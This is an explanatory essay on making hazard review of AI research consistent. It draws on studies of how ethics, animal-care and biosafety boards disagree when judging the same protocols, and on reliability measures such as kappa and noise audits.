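# Consistent hazard review for AI research: lessons from ethics and biosafety boards

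## What hazard review is and how agreement between reviewers is measured

Hazard review means judging, before a team carries out or publishes research, what harm the work could cause and what conditions it should meet. Universities and hospitals have had committees do this for decades for experiments on people, on animals and with dangerous microbes. Universities, funders, companies and conferences increasingly ask reviewers similar questions about artificial intelligence (AI) research, a field with far less practice in answering them.

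In an invented example, a university group wants to test whether a language model can find exploitable flaws in widely used software. The group will give the model the source code of two hundred programs, let it work on each for a day, and count the flaws it finds. The group will then publish the scores, the list of programs and the software that steers the model. A reviewer of this plan must say what harm the project could do and on what conditions it should go ahead.

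Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about this case. One points out that developers and governments need to know when a model becomes good at breaking into systems, which the test measures. She approves, provided the group reports every flaw to the people who maintain the program before it publishes anything. Her colleague replies that developers could also train models to score well on a public test, and that the steering software would help an attacker as much as a researcher. He wants the group to withhold the software. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much the release would help an attacker who already has a capable model. They also disagree about what a reviewer should consider, since he counts what strangers may do with the results and she mostly counts what the group does. Classifying the project as safety research (work meant to reduce risks from AI) or capabilities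 research (work meant to make systems more able) doesn't help, because it is both.

### The boards that already do this work

Four kinds of board in the United States have faced comparable questions. A board here means any committee that reviews research proposals for ethics or safety. It reviews a written plan, called the protocol, and reaches a decision, called the verdict (approve, approve with changes, or refuse).

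The institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human participants, as does its British counterpart, the research ethics committee. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, explains that the federal rule requires members to have enough professional competence to judge the research, diverse backgrounds, and knowledge of the law, professional standards and the institution's own commitments. They must check that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that participants are selected fairly. They do this before the study begins and again as evidence accumulates. Rosenfeld adds that plainly unethical proposals have become rare, so much of a board's influence comes from refining studies that will go ahead anyway. Comparing outright refusals is therefore a poor way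 to find differences between boards.

An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews research on animals. Federal rules require the committee to include a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution, and it must approve the treatment of the animals before the work starts.

The institutional biosafety committee, or IBC, reviews work with recombinant DNA and, at most institutions, other biological hazards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, described the committee's membership in its *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009). An IBC has at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution, who together can assess the safety of recombinant DNA research and identify risks to public health or the environment. The 2024 edition of the NIH's guidelines has the same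 minimums, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. So does the draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), released in August 2026, which would extend the committees' remit to biohazards generally. Under that draft, an IBC would make its own assessment of the containment an experiment needs, check the facilities and staff training, and approve the work for no more than three years at a time. In the same document, the NIH calls IRBs, animal care committees and IBCs the "three foundational pillars" of institutional oversight.

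An IBC mainly reviews the risk of accidents. Dual-use review panels handle the risk that results will be deliberately misused, and they have worked with the term dual-use research of concern (DURC). NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication of Dual Use* (2014) defines DURC as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" narrows the definition, because almost any biological finding has some conceivable bad use. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the policies built on this term. It concentrates on experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. An institution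 that proposes such work needs a review entity of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no stake in the project. The government encourages institutions to add local residents and members of the IBC. The review entity and the researcher weigh risks and benefits together before the proposal reaches a funder, and a federal body advises the funder before any award.

### Harm to participants and harm from results

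None of these boards would have much to review in the flaw-finding test, which involves no animals, biological material or human participants. Even if the group added interviews with programmers, an IRB would review the interviews but not the test's scores. This is because, under the federal rule in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), an IRB should consider only the risks and benefits that may result from the research itself, not the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. The rule's example of such an effect, reproduced in East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval*, is an effect on public policy.

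Long-range effects are most of what there is to review in AI research. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared IRBs with NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, which in 2020 began requiring authors to describe the wider consequences of their work. IRBs review the narrow impacts of the research process, and do so early. NeurIPS asked about broad impacts, including future applications, but only once the research was complete. By the time the flaw-finding group submits its paper, the steering software exists and the model has already produced its list of flaws, so a reviewer can influence little beyond what the group publishes. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, found the same narrow focus in their own field, language technology, where ethical review emphasises effects on individual subjects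 over effects on society.

Widening the question makes it harder to answer. A board that asks about participants can usually find out who they are and what will happen to them, but judging the risk of misuse requires speculation, as NIH conceded in its guide. The agency also warned that the scientists on a panel may be more used to assessing the benefits of research than its risks. Researchers struggle with the question too. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying for a British grant had to list the environmental, health, societal and other impacts their work might have. Very few addressed environmental impacts and none addressed future societal ones. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some said in interviews that they felt out of their depth.

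Even the basic terms are hard to define. When Kaffee and three colleagues showed language-technology researchers a one-sentence definition of dual use, 56% of the 48 who completed the survey agreed with it, yet most found it too vague, and some asked what "harmful" meant. The team then narrowed the definition to the malicious reuse of technical work developed without harmful intent, which excludes unintended side effects. This definition suits a study of misuse but is too narrow for hazard review, because a model that strays onto a live server during the flaw-finding test can damage it without anyone acting maliciously.

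### Reliability and validity

Reviewers can differ over the facts, how to weigh them and what counts as harm. Reliability is how closely independent reviewers of the same case agree, and validity is how closely their verdicts match the real risk.

Suppose ten boards review the flaw-finding test and each applies the IRB rule to the letter. All ten find no human participants and raise no objection, so reliability is perfect. But no board has asked whether the released software would help an attacker, and if that risk is large, all ten verdicts are wrong for the same reason.

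In *Noise*, Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman use two teams of shooters to show that judgments can agree and still be wrong. One team's shots cluster tightly, low and to the left of the bullseye. The other team's shots are centred on the bullseye but scattered all over the target, and none hits it. They call the shared error bias and the scatter noise, and both add to total error in the same way. For numerical estimates, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the scatter. If the true chance that a project leads to serious harm is 10%, three boards that all put it at 2% have no scatter and an average squared error of 64. Three boards that put it at 4%, 10% and 16% disagree badly, but their average squared error is lower, at 24.

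Sibony remarked in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. The same is true of two boards that give different estimates of the same risk from the same protocol. It is less clearly true of the final verdict, which also depends on how much risk a community will accept for a given benefit, so two careful boards may reach different verdicts without either having made a mistake. Rosenfeld therefore objects only to arbitrary variation. He considers a difference a sign of good decision-making if it rests on differing facts and the board explains it well, and he finds inappropriately consistent decisions as troubling as arbitrarily inconsistent ones.

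Validity is much harder to measure than reliability. Rosenfeld notes that measuring how much harm IRBs prevent would require a comparison group exposed to research without review, which is impossible or very difficult to arrange. In hazard review, there is also no way to observe what a refused project would have done, and misuse of an approved one may come years later and be impossible to trace to the paper. So most of the available evidence concerns reliability.

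Two boards can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. For example, both might approve the flaw-finding test with changes, but one wants the group to delay publication until maintainers have repaired their programs, while the other accepts the timing and wants the steering software kept private. A tally of verdicts would show agreement, even though the researchers have two different sets of instructions. Rosenfeld describes a similar problem in medical research, where sponsors scramble to meet sometimes conflicting requirements from different IRBs.

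### Why 95% agreement can mean little

Reliability can be measured as the share of cases on which two boards give the same verdict, but this measure is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two boards each review the same 100 projects and can only approve or refuse each one.

| | Board B approves | Board B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A approves | 95 | 3 | 98 |
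| Board A refuses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

The two boards agree on 95 of 100 projects, but they disagree on all five that either board thought worth stopping. Two boards that approved nearly everything and chose their few refusals at random would agree about as often.

Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

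Chance agreement is how often two boards would agree if each kept its own refusal rate but chose which projects to refuse at random. Board A approves 98% of projects and Board B 97%, so both would approve the same project 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506 of the time. Both would refuse it 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9512, slightly more than the boards' actual agreement of 0.95. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is (0.95 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512), or about −0.02, so the boards agree no more often than they would by chance.

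Suppose the same two boards review a harder set of 100 projects. They both approve 48, both refuse 47 and split on five, with Board A alone approving three and Board B alone approving two. Raw agreement is again 95%, but chance agreement drops to 0.50, so kappa is 0.90.

Kappa is unstable when refusals are rare because it then depends on a handful of cases. If the two projects that Board A refused in the table had been among the three that Board B refused, raw agreement would have risen only from 95% to 99%, but kappa would have risen from −0.02 to about 0.80. Reports of kappa from ordinary caseloads should therefore include the underlying table, and a study needs enough troublesome cases for boards to refuse if it is to produce a stable figure. Basic kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so "approve" against "approve with changes" counts as much as "approve" against "refuse". Finally,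 kappa measures only reliability. No statistic computed from the ten boards' verdicts would show that they had overlooked the attacker.

### Three sources of disagreement

Measuring disagreement requires giving the same case to several reviewers or boards and comparing the results, which is called a noise audit. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman recommends this as the first step for an organisation that wants to deal with noise, and explains that nobody can detect noise in a single judgement, only in the statistics of many. The results tend to surprise the people in charge. Sibony and Sunstein report a study of an insurance company whose underwriters varied five times as much as executives had expected, and another of criminal judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

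A gap of that size can have several causes, and a hypothetical audit shows how to tell them apart. In it, two boards score three AI projects for hazard, from 1 (negligible) to 10 (extreme).

| Project | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw-finding test | 8 | 3 |
| Cheaper method of training models | 6 | 4 |
| Collection of personal posts from web forums | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

Board A is stricter by two points on average. Sibony and Sunstein call this level noise. If it were the only difference, Board B's scores would be 6, 4 and 2, and the boards would still rank the projects in the same order.

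The two boards' rankings are exactly reversed. Board A is most alarmed by the flaw-finding test, while Board B, which perhaps has a privacy lawyer and no security engineer, is most alarmed by the forum posts. This is pattern noise, which Sibony and Sunstein say is in many cases the largest of the three sources. It is also hard to remove because it reflects what the members know and value. Asking Board B to be stricter would raise its scores without changing its ranking.

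The remaining source is occasion noise, which is a board's own inconsistency from day to day. Members are tired or rushed at one meeting and fresh at the next. If Board A saw the flaw-finding test again six months later, without recognising it, and scored it 6, the two-point drop could not come from a difference between boards. Unless auditors repeat some cases in this way, they will mistake this inconsistency for a difference in outlook between boards.

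A full audit therefore needs several boards, several cases for each, and some cases that are reviewed twice. Few real boards have time for this. A simpler design is to send one proposal to many boards. This shows how much their decisions vary, but not whether the strict boards would also be strict on other proposals.

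## Experiments in which several boards judged the same study

Since at least 1982, researchers have run noise audits of ethics boards and animal care committees. Some researchers wrote deliberately faulty proposals, and others used real ones. In some tests the boards knew about the comparison, and in others they thought the proposal was a routine submission.

### Proposals with known faults

A planted test case is a made-up or already judged proposal that someone submits to see how a board handles it. Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz used three in their 1982 study. Each raised serious ethical issues, had flaws in its scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form. Goldman and Katz sent all three to 32 IRBs at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 reviewed them and wrote down their judgements.

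Accounts of the verdicts conflict. According to the paper's abstract, the boards agreed in not approving the protocols but gave different reasons. According to the summary in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the boards' judgements differed and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Both could be true, since a board can approve a design but withhold approval of the protocol because of its consent form. Still, the study is weak evidence that boards agree on verdicts. The evidence about their reasons is stronger. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but did not identify the same deficiencies, so a researcher who corrected everything one board had noticed could still have been turned down by the next.

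The chair of one participating board later rejected Goldman and Katz's conclusion that boards needed more regulation to make them consistent, and also denied that judging the scientific design was a board's job. If the chair was right about the board's job, a board that passed a badly designed study had made no mistake. The question is still unsettled. Trace and Kolstoe, in *Reviewing code consistency is important*, point out that British guidance tells ethics committees not to carry out additional scientific review, but that committees still do it. They defend the practice because a badly designed study wastes resources and may put people at risk for nothing. In animal research, according to the scoping review *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, several countries, including the US and Canada, do not require a review of scientific validity. Some of the disagreement in these experiments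 may therefore come from different views of what a board is for.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, ran a harsher test in 2008 and 2009. Kutz described it to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research* (2009). GAO investigators invented a medical company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance. The investigators left parts of the protocol vague and sent it to three independent IRBs, private boards that review research for outside companies.

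The first board asked only for minor edits, mainly a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could follow, and then approved the study 7 to 0. In its minutes, the board called the device "probably very safe" and recorded that it needed no risk assessment because the company had said the FDA had already cleared it for sale. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. The board also approved the protocol without seeing the results of the animal tests it mentioned.

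The second board asked for those results, and its manager later told the investigators that she had worried about infection and sepsis. The third board voted unanimously to reject the protocol. One member, who said he had 15 years' experience there, called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

Unlike most comparisons of boards, this one has something close to a right answer, because no board should have approved a device with no proven test history on the strength of a false claim. Two boards did well by that standard and one did badly. But all three wrongly accepted the forged licence and the invented career without question.

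The GAO's test cannot show how common lax boards are. The investigators searched online for independent boards and chose only three, all with relatively light paperwork. After the first round of comments, they also withdrew the protocol from the two boards that had criticized it, because the investigators lacked the expertise to respond. The test still shows why a few lax boards might matter, since a company that can choose its board needs only one approval. The board that approved the GAO's protocol advertised the speed of its reviews and had approved trials of experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies.

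### Real proposals before a second or third committee

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, used real protocols rather than faulty proposals written for the experiment, which may be unlike anything a board normally sees. They recruited a random sample of 50 American animal care committees, and each supplied three protocols on animal behaviour that it had recently reviewed. Each of the 150 protocols was then reviewed a second time by another committee in the sample.

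The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated, so the first committee's decision did not help predict the second's. In most cases where one committee disapproved a proposal, the other had approved it. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, an essay on why scientists choose animal studies over clinical ones, adds that home committees had approved almost all of the protocols, while outside committees approved only a small percentage. The essay concludes that committees favour their own colleagues.

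Home committees may be more lenient because they favour their own researchers, but also because they know the laboratories and can easily ask what an unclear passage means. With such a wide gap in strictness, home and outside committees will rarely agree. Suppose home committees approve 95% of protocols and outside committees approve 20%, and the decisions are otherwise independent. Both then approve 19% of protocols and both refuse 4%, so they disagree on the remaining 77%. Because home committees refuse so few, a statistical test can hardly detect whether both kinds of committee worry about the same protocols. The result is therefore strong evidence that approval depended on which committee a researcher faced, but weaker evidence that the committees would have ranked the protocols differently.

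Committees also differ in procedure, and one might send back for changes what another would approve with conditions, so Plous and Herzog looked at individual opinions as well. According to their research plan in the grant database Grantome, about 500 committee members were to rate the proposals on qualities such as scientific merit and clinical value. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, reports that members disagreed significantly on every aspect except the pain the animals could expect, the only one for which they had detailed criteria. Differences in procedure therefore cannot fully explain why committees reach different decisions.

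The protocols may have contributed to the disagreement, since two committees that have to guess what a researcher intends can easily guess differently. Reviewers judged that 61% of the protocols had at least one serious weakness: they were hard or impossible to understand, had a poor research design, or did not make a convincing case for the type and number of animals.

Varga also describes an earlier study, in which Rebecca Dresser gave 32 American animal committees four hypothetical protocols involving common procedures. The committees generally agreed that the researchers should refine the experiments to reduce pain and distress. They agreed less on how to assess whether the research justified using animals. A veterinarian can give practical advice on reducing pain, but to decide whether the research is justified, a committee must weigh the animals' suffering against knowledge that the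 research has not yet produced.

*Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) reports a more closely controlled comparison of three research ethics committees in one English health region. Angell, who administered the committees, picked 18 applications to cover several types of study and both new and experienced applicants. Each application had one lead committee, and the applicant received only that committee's letter. The other two committees reviewed the application as a dummy, placed among the ordinary items for their meetings. Nothing on the papers identified the dummy, but members had agreed to take part and may sometimes have guessed which application it was. Over a year, each committee led on six applications and reviewed twelve dummies.

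A committee could give a favourable, provisional or unfavourable opinion, or rule that the application was outside its remit. A provisional opinion meant that the committee wanted changes or more information. All three committees gave the same opinion on 11 applications, and for 10 of those the opinion was provisional. They did not all agree on the other seven.

| Application | Type of study | Committee 1 | Committee 2 | Committee 3 |
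|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Non-intervention | Provisional | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| 7 | Intervention | Provisional | Provisional | Unfavourable |
| 8 | Intervention | Provisional | Provisional | Favourable |
| 9 | Intervention | Unfavourable | Outside remit | Provisional |
| 10 | Qualitative | Provisional | Provisional | Unfavourable |
| 12 | Qualitative | Provisional | Outside remit | Provisional |
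| 13 | Qualitative | Provisional | Provisional | Unfavourable |

Differences in overall strictness, or level noise, do not explain all the disagreement. Committee 3 looked the strictest, with five unfavourable opinions against two for each of the others. But it also gave the only favourable opinion, and it was willing to consider changes to application 9, which Committee 1 refused. The committees agreed least about refusals. Six of the 18 applications were refused by at least one committee, but only one was refused by all three.

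Angell and colleagues counted the single favourable opinion as provisional and calculated a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.286. Two committees picked at random agreed on 76% of the applications, but about 80% of all opinions were provisional, so chance alone would produce agreement on 66%. With only 18 applications, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to a good deal of it. The committees agreed on five of six non-intervention studies but on only two of five that changed patients' care, a difference that chance could easily produce.

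This study compared only verdicts, so the ten applications with three provisional opinions each may still have drawn three different lists of demands.

### One application before twenty committees

England's Health Research Authority (HRA), which coordinates 67 research ethics committees, runs an audit that looks at reasons as well. It calls the audit Shared Ethical Debate. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, describe how an exercise works:

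1. The HRA asks a research team for permission to reuse a real application that has already received its final opinion.
2. It circulates the application to about twenty committees, which know that this is an exercise.
3. Each committee discusses the application at one of its normal meetings. It cannot question the researchers in person or in writing.
4. The committee sends its minutes, including its opinion and the points it wants the researchers to address, to a coordinator.
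5. The coordinator compares the opinions and the concerns behind them. The HRA sends the results to the committees and uses them to plan training and guidance.

Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises by splitting the minutes into separate comments and grouping them into themes, such as whether participants would understand the limits of confidentiality.

Exercise 19 used a placebo-controlled trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine of the 15 committees gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one. Their minutes contained 130 themes, but only eight of these appeared in the minutes of more than half the committees. The most common was the trial's objectives and outcomes, which 14 committees queried or commented on. Ten commented on worsening infections or the detection of side effects. Eight asked about the collection of human tissue,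 and they interpreted the word "storage" in the Human Tissue Act differently. Most of the remaining themes were administrative, including 37 about the information sheets for participants. The minutes did not make clear why some committees refused the trial and others with similar concerns did not.

The application in Exercise 20 was for a feasibility study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share a bed with their parents. Fifteen of the 20 committees gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. This time there were 87 themes, 14 of which were raised by at least half of the committees. Nineteen committees commented on the use of the box and 13 on the vouchers for participants. The unfavourable opinions were based either on safety or on the inclusion of vulnerable young mothers, which other committees considered a necessary part of the research.

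To measure such differences, Trace and Kolstoe devised a consistency score. They call a theme a top theme if more than half of the committees raised it, although their lists also include some that exactly half raised. A committee's score is the number of top themes it raised divided by the number of all themes it raised. A score of 1 means that every theme it raised was a top theme, and 0 means that none was. The average was 0.23 in Exercise 19 and 0.35 in Exercise 20, so roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the themes a typical committee raised were ones that most of the others did not raise.

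The score falls when a committee raises points outside the top themes. In Exercise 19, one committee raised nine themes, four of them top themes, and scored 0.44. Another raised 35 themes, five of them top themes, and scored only 0.14, although it had covered more of the shared concerns. A committee that made a single obvious comment would score a perfect 1, while one that alone spotted a hidden danger would score lower for mentioning it. The score also does not distinguish positive comments from negative ones, so a committee that praised the vouchers and one that condemned them would count as agreeing. It can be used to identify committees that differed from the majority, but not to determine which side was right.

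The exercises also have weaknesses. Trace and Kolstoe suspect that some committees tried too hard because they knew they were being compared, while others said strangely little, perhaps because they had real applications waiting. The number of themes per committee in Exercise 19 ranged from 9 to 37, though part of that range may reflect differences in the quality of the minutes. The committees were also not allowed to contact the researchers, whereas a committee normally gets answers to its questions before it decides. Two-thirds of the committees in Exercise 19 raised safety concerns that the researchers had tried to address in their documents, and a short conversation might have settled some of these concerns.

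### A comparison hidden from the committees

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) avoided both problems in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*. They submitted one application to 12 committees whose members did not know about the comparison, and answered the committees' questions.

The application was for WHEAT, a trial in premature babies who need a blood transfusion. Some doctors stop milk feeds around the transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which practice carries the lower risk of a serious gut disease. The trial would assign babies to one or the other at random. Gale and colleagues built in four features meant to make it cheaper and faster:

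- It would take all its data from existing electronic records.
- The information sheet for parents was only two pages long.
- The sheet suggested that babies outside the trial might face more risk than those in it.
- Consent was opt-out, so staff would enrol a baby unless the parents declined.

The HRA asked 88 committees whether they would accept a future unannounced test of this kind, and 27 agreed. The researchers chose 12 that had different administrative coordinators and whose meetings they could attend. The committees received the application through the usual online system. Four coordinators noticed that other committees had received it too, and the HRA told them about the test, but the committee members remained unaware. The researchers attended six meetings and were available by telephone for the rest. They gave every committee standardised answers, defending the four features and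 accepting most other requests.

One committee refused the trial outright, and 11 asked for a written response. After the correspondence, nine of the 11 gave a favourable opinion and two refused, bringing the total refusals to three.

No committee objected to the use of electronic records. Ten objected to the passage about the benefits of taking part, usually because they thought it might pressure parents. All nine committees that eventually approved the trial accepted a milder wording. One committee wanted the information sheet rewritten to ensure it covered everything in the official guidance, while another found it too long and complex for parents in that situation.

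The verdicts depended on how each committee viewed opt-out consent. According to the results Gale and colleagues published for each committee, four had no concerns about it, five accepted it after further explanation or with conditions, and three refused the trial because of it. These three gave different reasons. One accepted that opt-out consent could be justified in some studies, but not in this one. Another argued that staff should ask parents because they would have the opportunity to do so. The third did not recognise the concept and called it "recruitment without consent". Among the committees that approved the trial, one worried that asking parents to sign a form to opt out would put pressure on them, while another wanted an opt-out form that parents could keep.

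Gale and colleagues wanted the trial to go ahead and thought that the three refusing committees had given too little weight to the parents and health professionals who had helped design it. If a committee refuses a study after a well-argued reply, they suggest that researchers submit it to another committee, as HRA guidance permits. This makes the disagreement more consequential, because with nine committees in favour and three against, a second attempt would probably succeed.

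Later experience did not settle who was right. *The WHEAT pilot trial* used opt-out consent, but *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent process*, a study of parents' and staff's experiences, found that staff had asked parents for their spoken agreement, partly because the paperwork required them to record consent actively and partly because they were used to it from other trials. The committees had therefore argued over a procedure that staff did not follow. The ethical dispute was still open when *Parent and practitioner experiences of opt-out consent in neonatal intensive care* appeared in 2025.

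### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on reasons

Trace and Kolstoe write that there have been more than twenty Shared Ethical Debate exercises. They report that verdicts have become more consistent over time, while the reasons recorded in the minutes still vary widely. The verdicts in these experiments only partly support this contrast, though other researchers have also drawn it and it is now a common summary of the literature.

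One way to compare these experiments is to count how many of the possible pairs of boards in each one gave the same verdict. Twelve boards, for example, make 66 pairs.

| Experiment | Boards | Verdicts | Pairs with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 3 | 18 applications, mostly provisional | 76% |
| Exercise 19 (herbal medicine) | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
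| Exercise 20 (sleep boxes) | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| WHEAT, first round | 12 | 11 asked for a response, 1 refused | 83% |
| WHEAT, final | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% |
| GAO's invented device | 3 | 1 approved, 2 rejected | 33% |

In Exercise 19, the committees agreed no more often than if each had tossed a coin to choose between "provisional" and "unfavourable", which would produce a match half the time. In the WHEAT exercise, agreement fell from 83% to 59% between the first round and the last. It fell because committees that would eventually approve and committees that would eventually refuse could both start by requesting more information, and had to choose only after the correspondence, not because their views had diverged. High agreement on provisional opinions, as in the study by Angell and colleagues, may hide similar splits.

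The contrast between verdicts and reasons also comes partly from how researchers measure them. A board usually chooses among three or four verdicts, so two boards will often agree by chance. The minutes of Exercise 19 contained 130 themes, so two boards were very unlikely to produce the same list. Even boards that thought very much alike would therefore seem to agree more on verdicts than on reasons. In a fairer test, researchers would ask each board for its one or two decisive reasons and compare those.

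The WHEAT exercise suggests that such a test could reverse the usual finding. Trace and Kolstoe applied their analysis to the exercise's minutes and found that all 12 committees had mentioned opt-out consent. The committees knew the main issue but disagreed about how to resolve it. More guidance on which issues to look for would not have helped them agree, but a ruling on when opt-out consent is acceptable might have.

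The percentages cannot be generalized to an ordinary caseload. Investigators chose most of these proposals because they were faulty, varied or likely to cause argument, and boards probably agree more about routine work. The boards also volunteered, and those that volunteer may be more careful or more confident than the rest. Sixty-one of the 88 committees that the HRA approached declined to join the WHEAT exercise, and ten of the 32 IRBs did not take part in the 1982 study. None of the boards had to judge how someone might misuse a study's results.

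## Records of real studies and of board meetings

Until recently, a medical trial at twenty American hospitals usually needed approval from each hospital's IRB. The IRBs received much the same protocol, and each produced its own letters, demands and approved consent form. These files record a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody planned.

The boards in these records were doing their ordinary work. Unlike most boards in the experiments with a common protocol, they had not volunteered for a comparison, and nobody had picked the study because it was likely to cause argument. But the boards did not receive quite the same case. At each hospital, a local investigator filled in the forms and answered the board's questions, well or badly, and some boards knew that others had already approved the study. Differences between two files can therefore come from the applicants or the hospitals as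 well as from the boards.

### Different demands for the same study

*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman and colleagues, 2001) compared 16 IRBs that had approved the same trial. The trial tested two ways of ventilating patients with acute lung injury, one of which pushed less air into the lungs with each breath. One board waived the requirement for informed consent, five allowed researchers to obtain consent by telephone, and three allowed them to enrol prisoners.

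The consent forms are easier to judge than those choices, several of which reasonable people could defend. Federal regulations list the basic elements that a form must contain, such as the risks and a statement that participation is voluntary. Only three of the 16 approved forms contained every element. Six lacked one, four lacked two, one lacked three, and two lacked four. The reading level required ranged from eighth grade to beyond the end of high school. The study measured validity to some extent as well as reliability, because 13 boards had approved a form that fell short of a written rule. It does not show how many patients went uninformed, since staff also explain a trial in conversation.

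*Variation in Institutional Review Board Responses to a Standard Protocol* (Stair, Reed and colleagues, 2001) surveyed the investigators in an asthma trial at 44 medical centres in 17 states, and all of them replied. Every board eventually approved the basic protocol, including the rules on who could enter the trial, the treatment and the data collection, but the boards differed in the changes they wanted. Eight approved the application with few or no changes, and the average across all 44 was 3.5 changes per site. Ninety-one per cent of the boards changed the consent form, 45% wanted changes to logistics or supervision, and 43% wanted changes to the research process.

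Those 44 final verdicts were all approvals, so the boards agreed perfectly. Kappa can't be calculated from them, because the agreement expected by chance is also 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The approvals are also not evidence that the boards could tell a safe study from a dangerous one, since they all reviewed the same study.

Boards can also disagree about the same study. *Multisite Research Ethics Review* (Ferguson and Master, 2016), a literature review, cites a study that some boards approved as minimal risk, without requiring consent, while others rejected it outright.

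Boards can disagree about the size of a risk even when they all let the work proceed. *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey of 42 cystic fibrosis centres, 31 of which replied, about how their boards had handled one study of the disease's genetics. The boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it an expedited review, which does not need a full meeting, and 24 sent it to the full board. Fifteen boards required two or more consent forms. Ten did not require the children's own agreement, called assent, in addition to their parents' permission.

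These ratings are more troubling than a difference in verdicts, because the same genetic study can hardly be almost harmless at one clinic and very dangerous at the next. Either some of the boards misjudged the risk, or they meant different things by "minimal" and "high". The second explanation remains possible whenever boards rate risk in words without defining them.

A board's demands can also change a study's results. *Variations among institutional review board reviews* (Dziak, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) examined the records of a study of health care quality that planned telephone interviews with 3,000 patients from 15 primary care sites. A coordinating centre wrote one protocol for all the sites and helped them submit it. Four sites had to notify patients before the study could contact them. Between 2% and 11% of patients refused where they were included unless they objected, compared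 with 37% at the single site where they had to opt in.

Suppose that two clinics give equally good care and that 20 of every 100 patients at each are dissatisfied. If the opt-in clinic loses 37 of its 100 patients from the study, including 15 dissatisfied ones, interviewers would find 5 dissatisfied patients among the remaining 63, or 8%. The clinic would then look much better than the other because of its board's decision. Dziak and colleagues did not show that dissatisfied patients were more likely to refuse, and because there was only one opt-in site, its patients may simply have been less willing to take part. They found that once interviewers had reached a patient, participation did not seem to depend on the notification procedure.

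Results differed when boards reviewed a study one after another. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015) report submitting two studies to 35 boards, 34 in Germany and one in Austria. One study screened children with unexplained pain for a rare inherited disease, and the other tested a device for removing blood clots after a stroke. For each study, the board at the coordinating hospital reviewed the application first, and the other boards received it only after that board had approved it. The two lead boards asked for 19 and 15 changes. None of the later boards asked for more than ten, and four accepted the earlier approval without a review of their own.

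The first board may have already corrected the worst faults, or the later boards may have trusted its judgement and reviewed less carefully. We cannot tell from the record which explanation is right, so agreement between boards that know of each other's decisions is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. No board objected to either study, but the stroke trial went on hold for scientific reasons after 15 boards had decided on it. Kästner and colleagues do not say what the reasons were, and the boards may have had no way to foresee them.

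### Delay, paper and new mistakes

Most of these researchers also recorded how long they waited. Green and colleagues (2006) reported the longest typical wait, in a study of how well 43 Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres followed guidelines for treating diabetes and high blood pressure.

| Study | Boards or sites | Days from submission to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Stair and colleagues (asthma trial) | 44 | Median 38; half took between 26 and 62 |
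| McWilliams and colleagues (genetic study) | 31 | Mean 32 for expedited review, 82 for full review; longest 252 |
| Dziak and colleagues (patient interviews) | 15 | 5 to 172 |
| Green and colleagues (use of guidelines) | 43 | Median 286 |
| Kästner and colleagues (screening and stroke) | 35 | Median 38.5; longest 130 |

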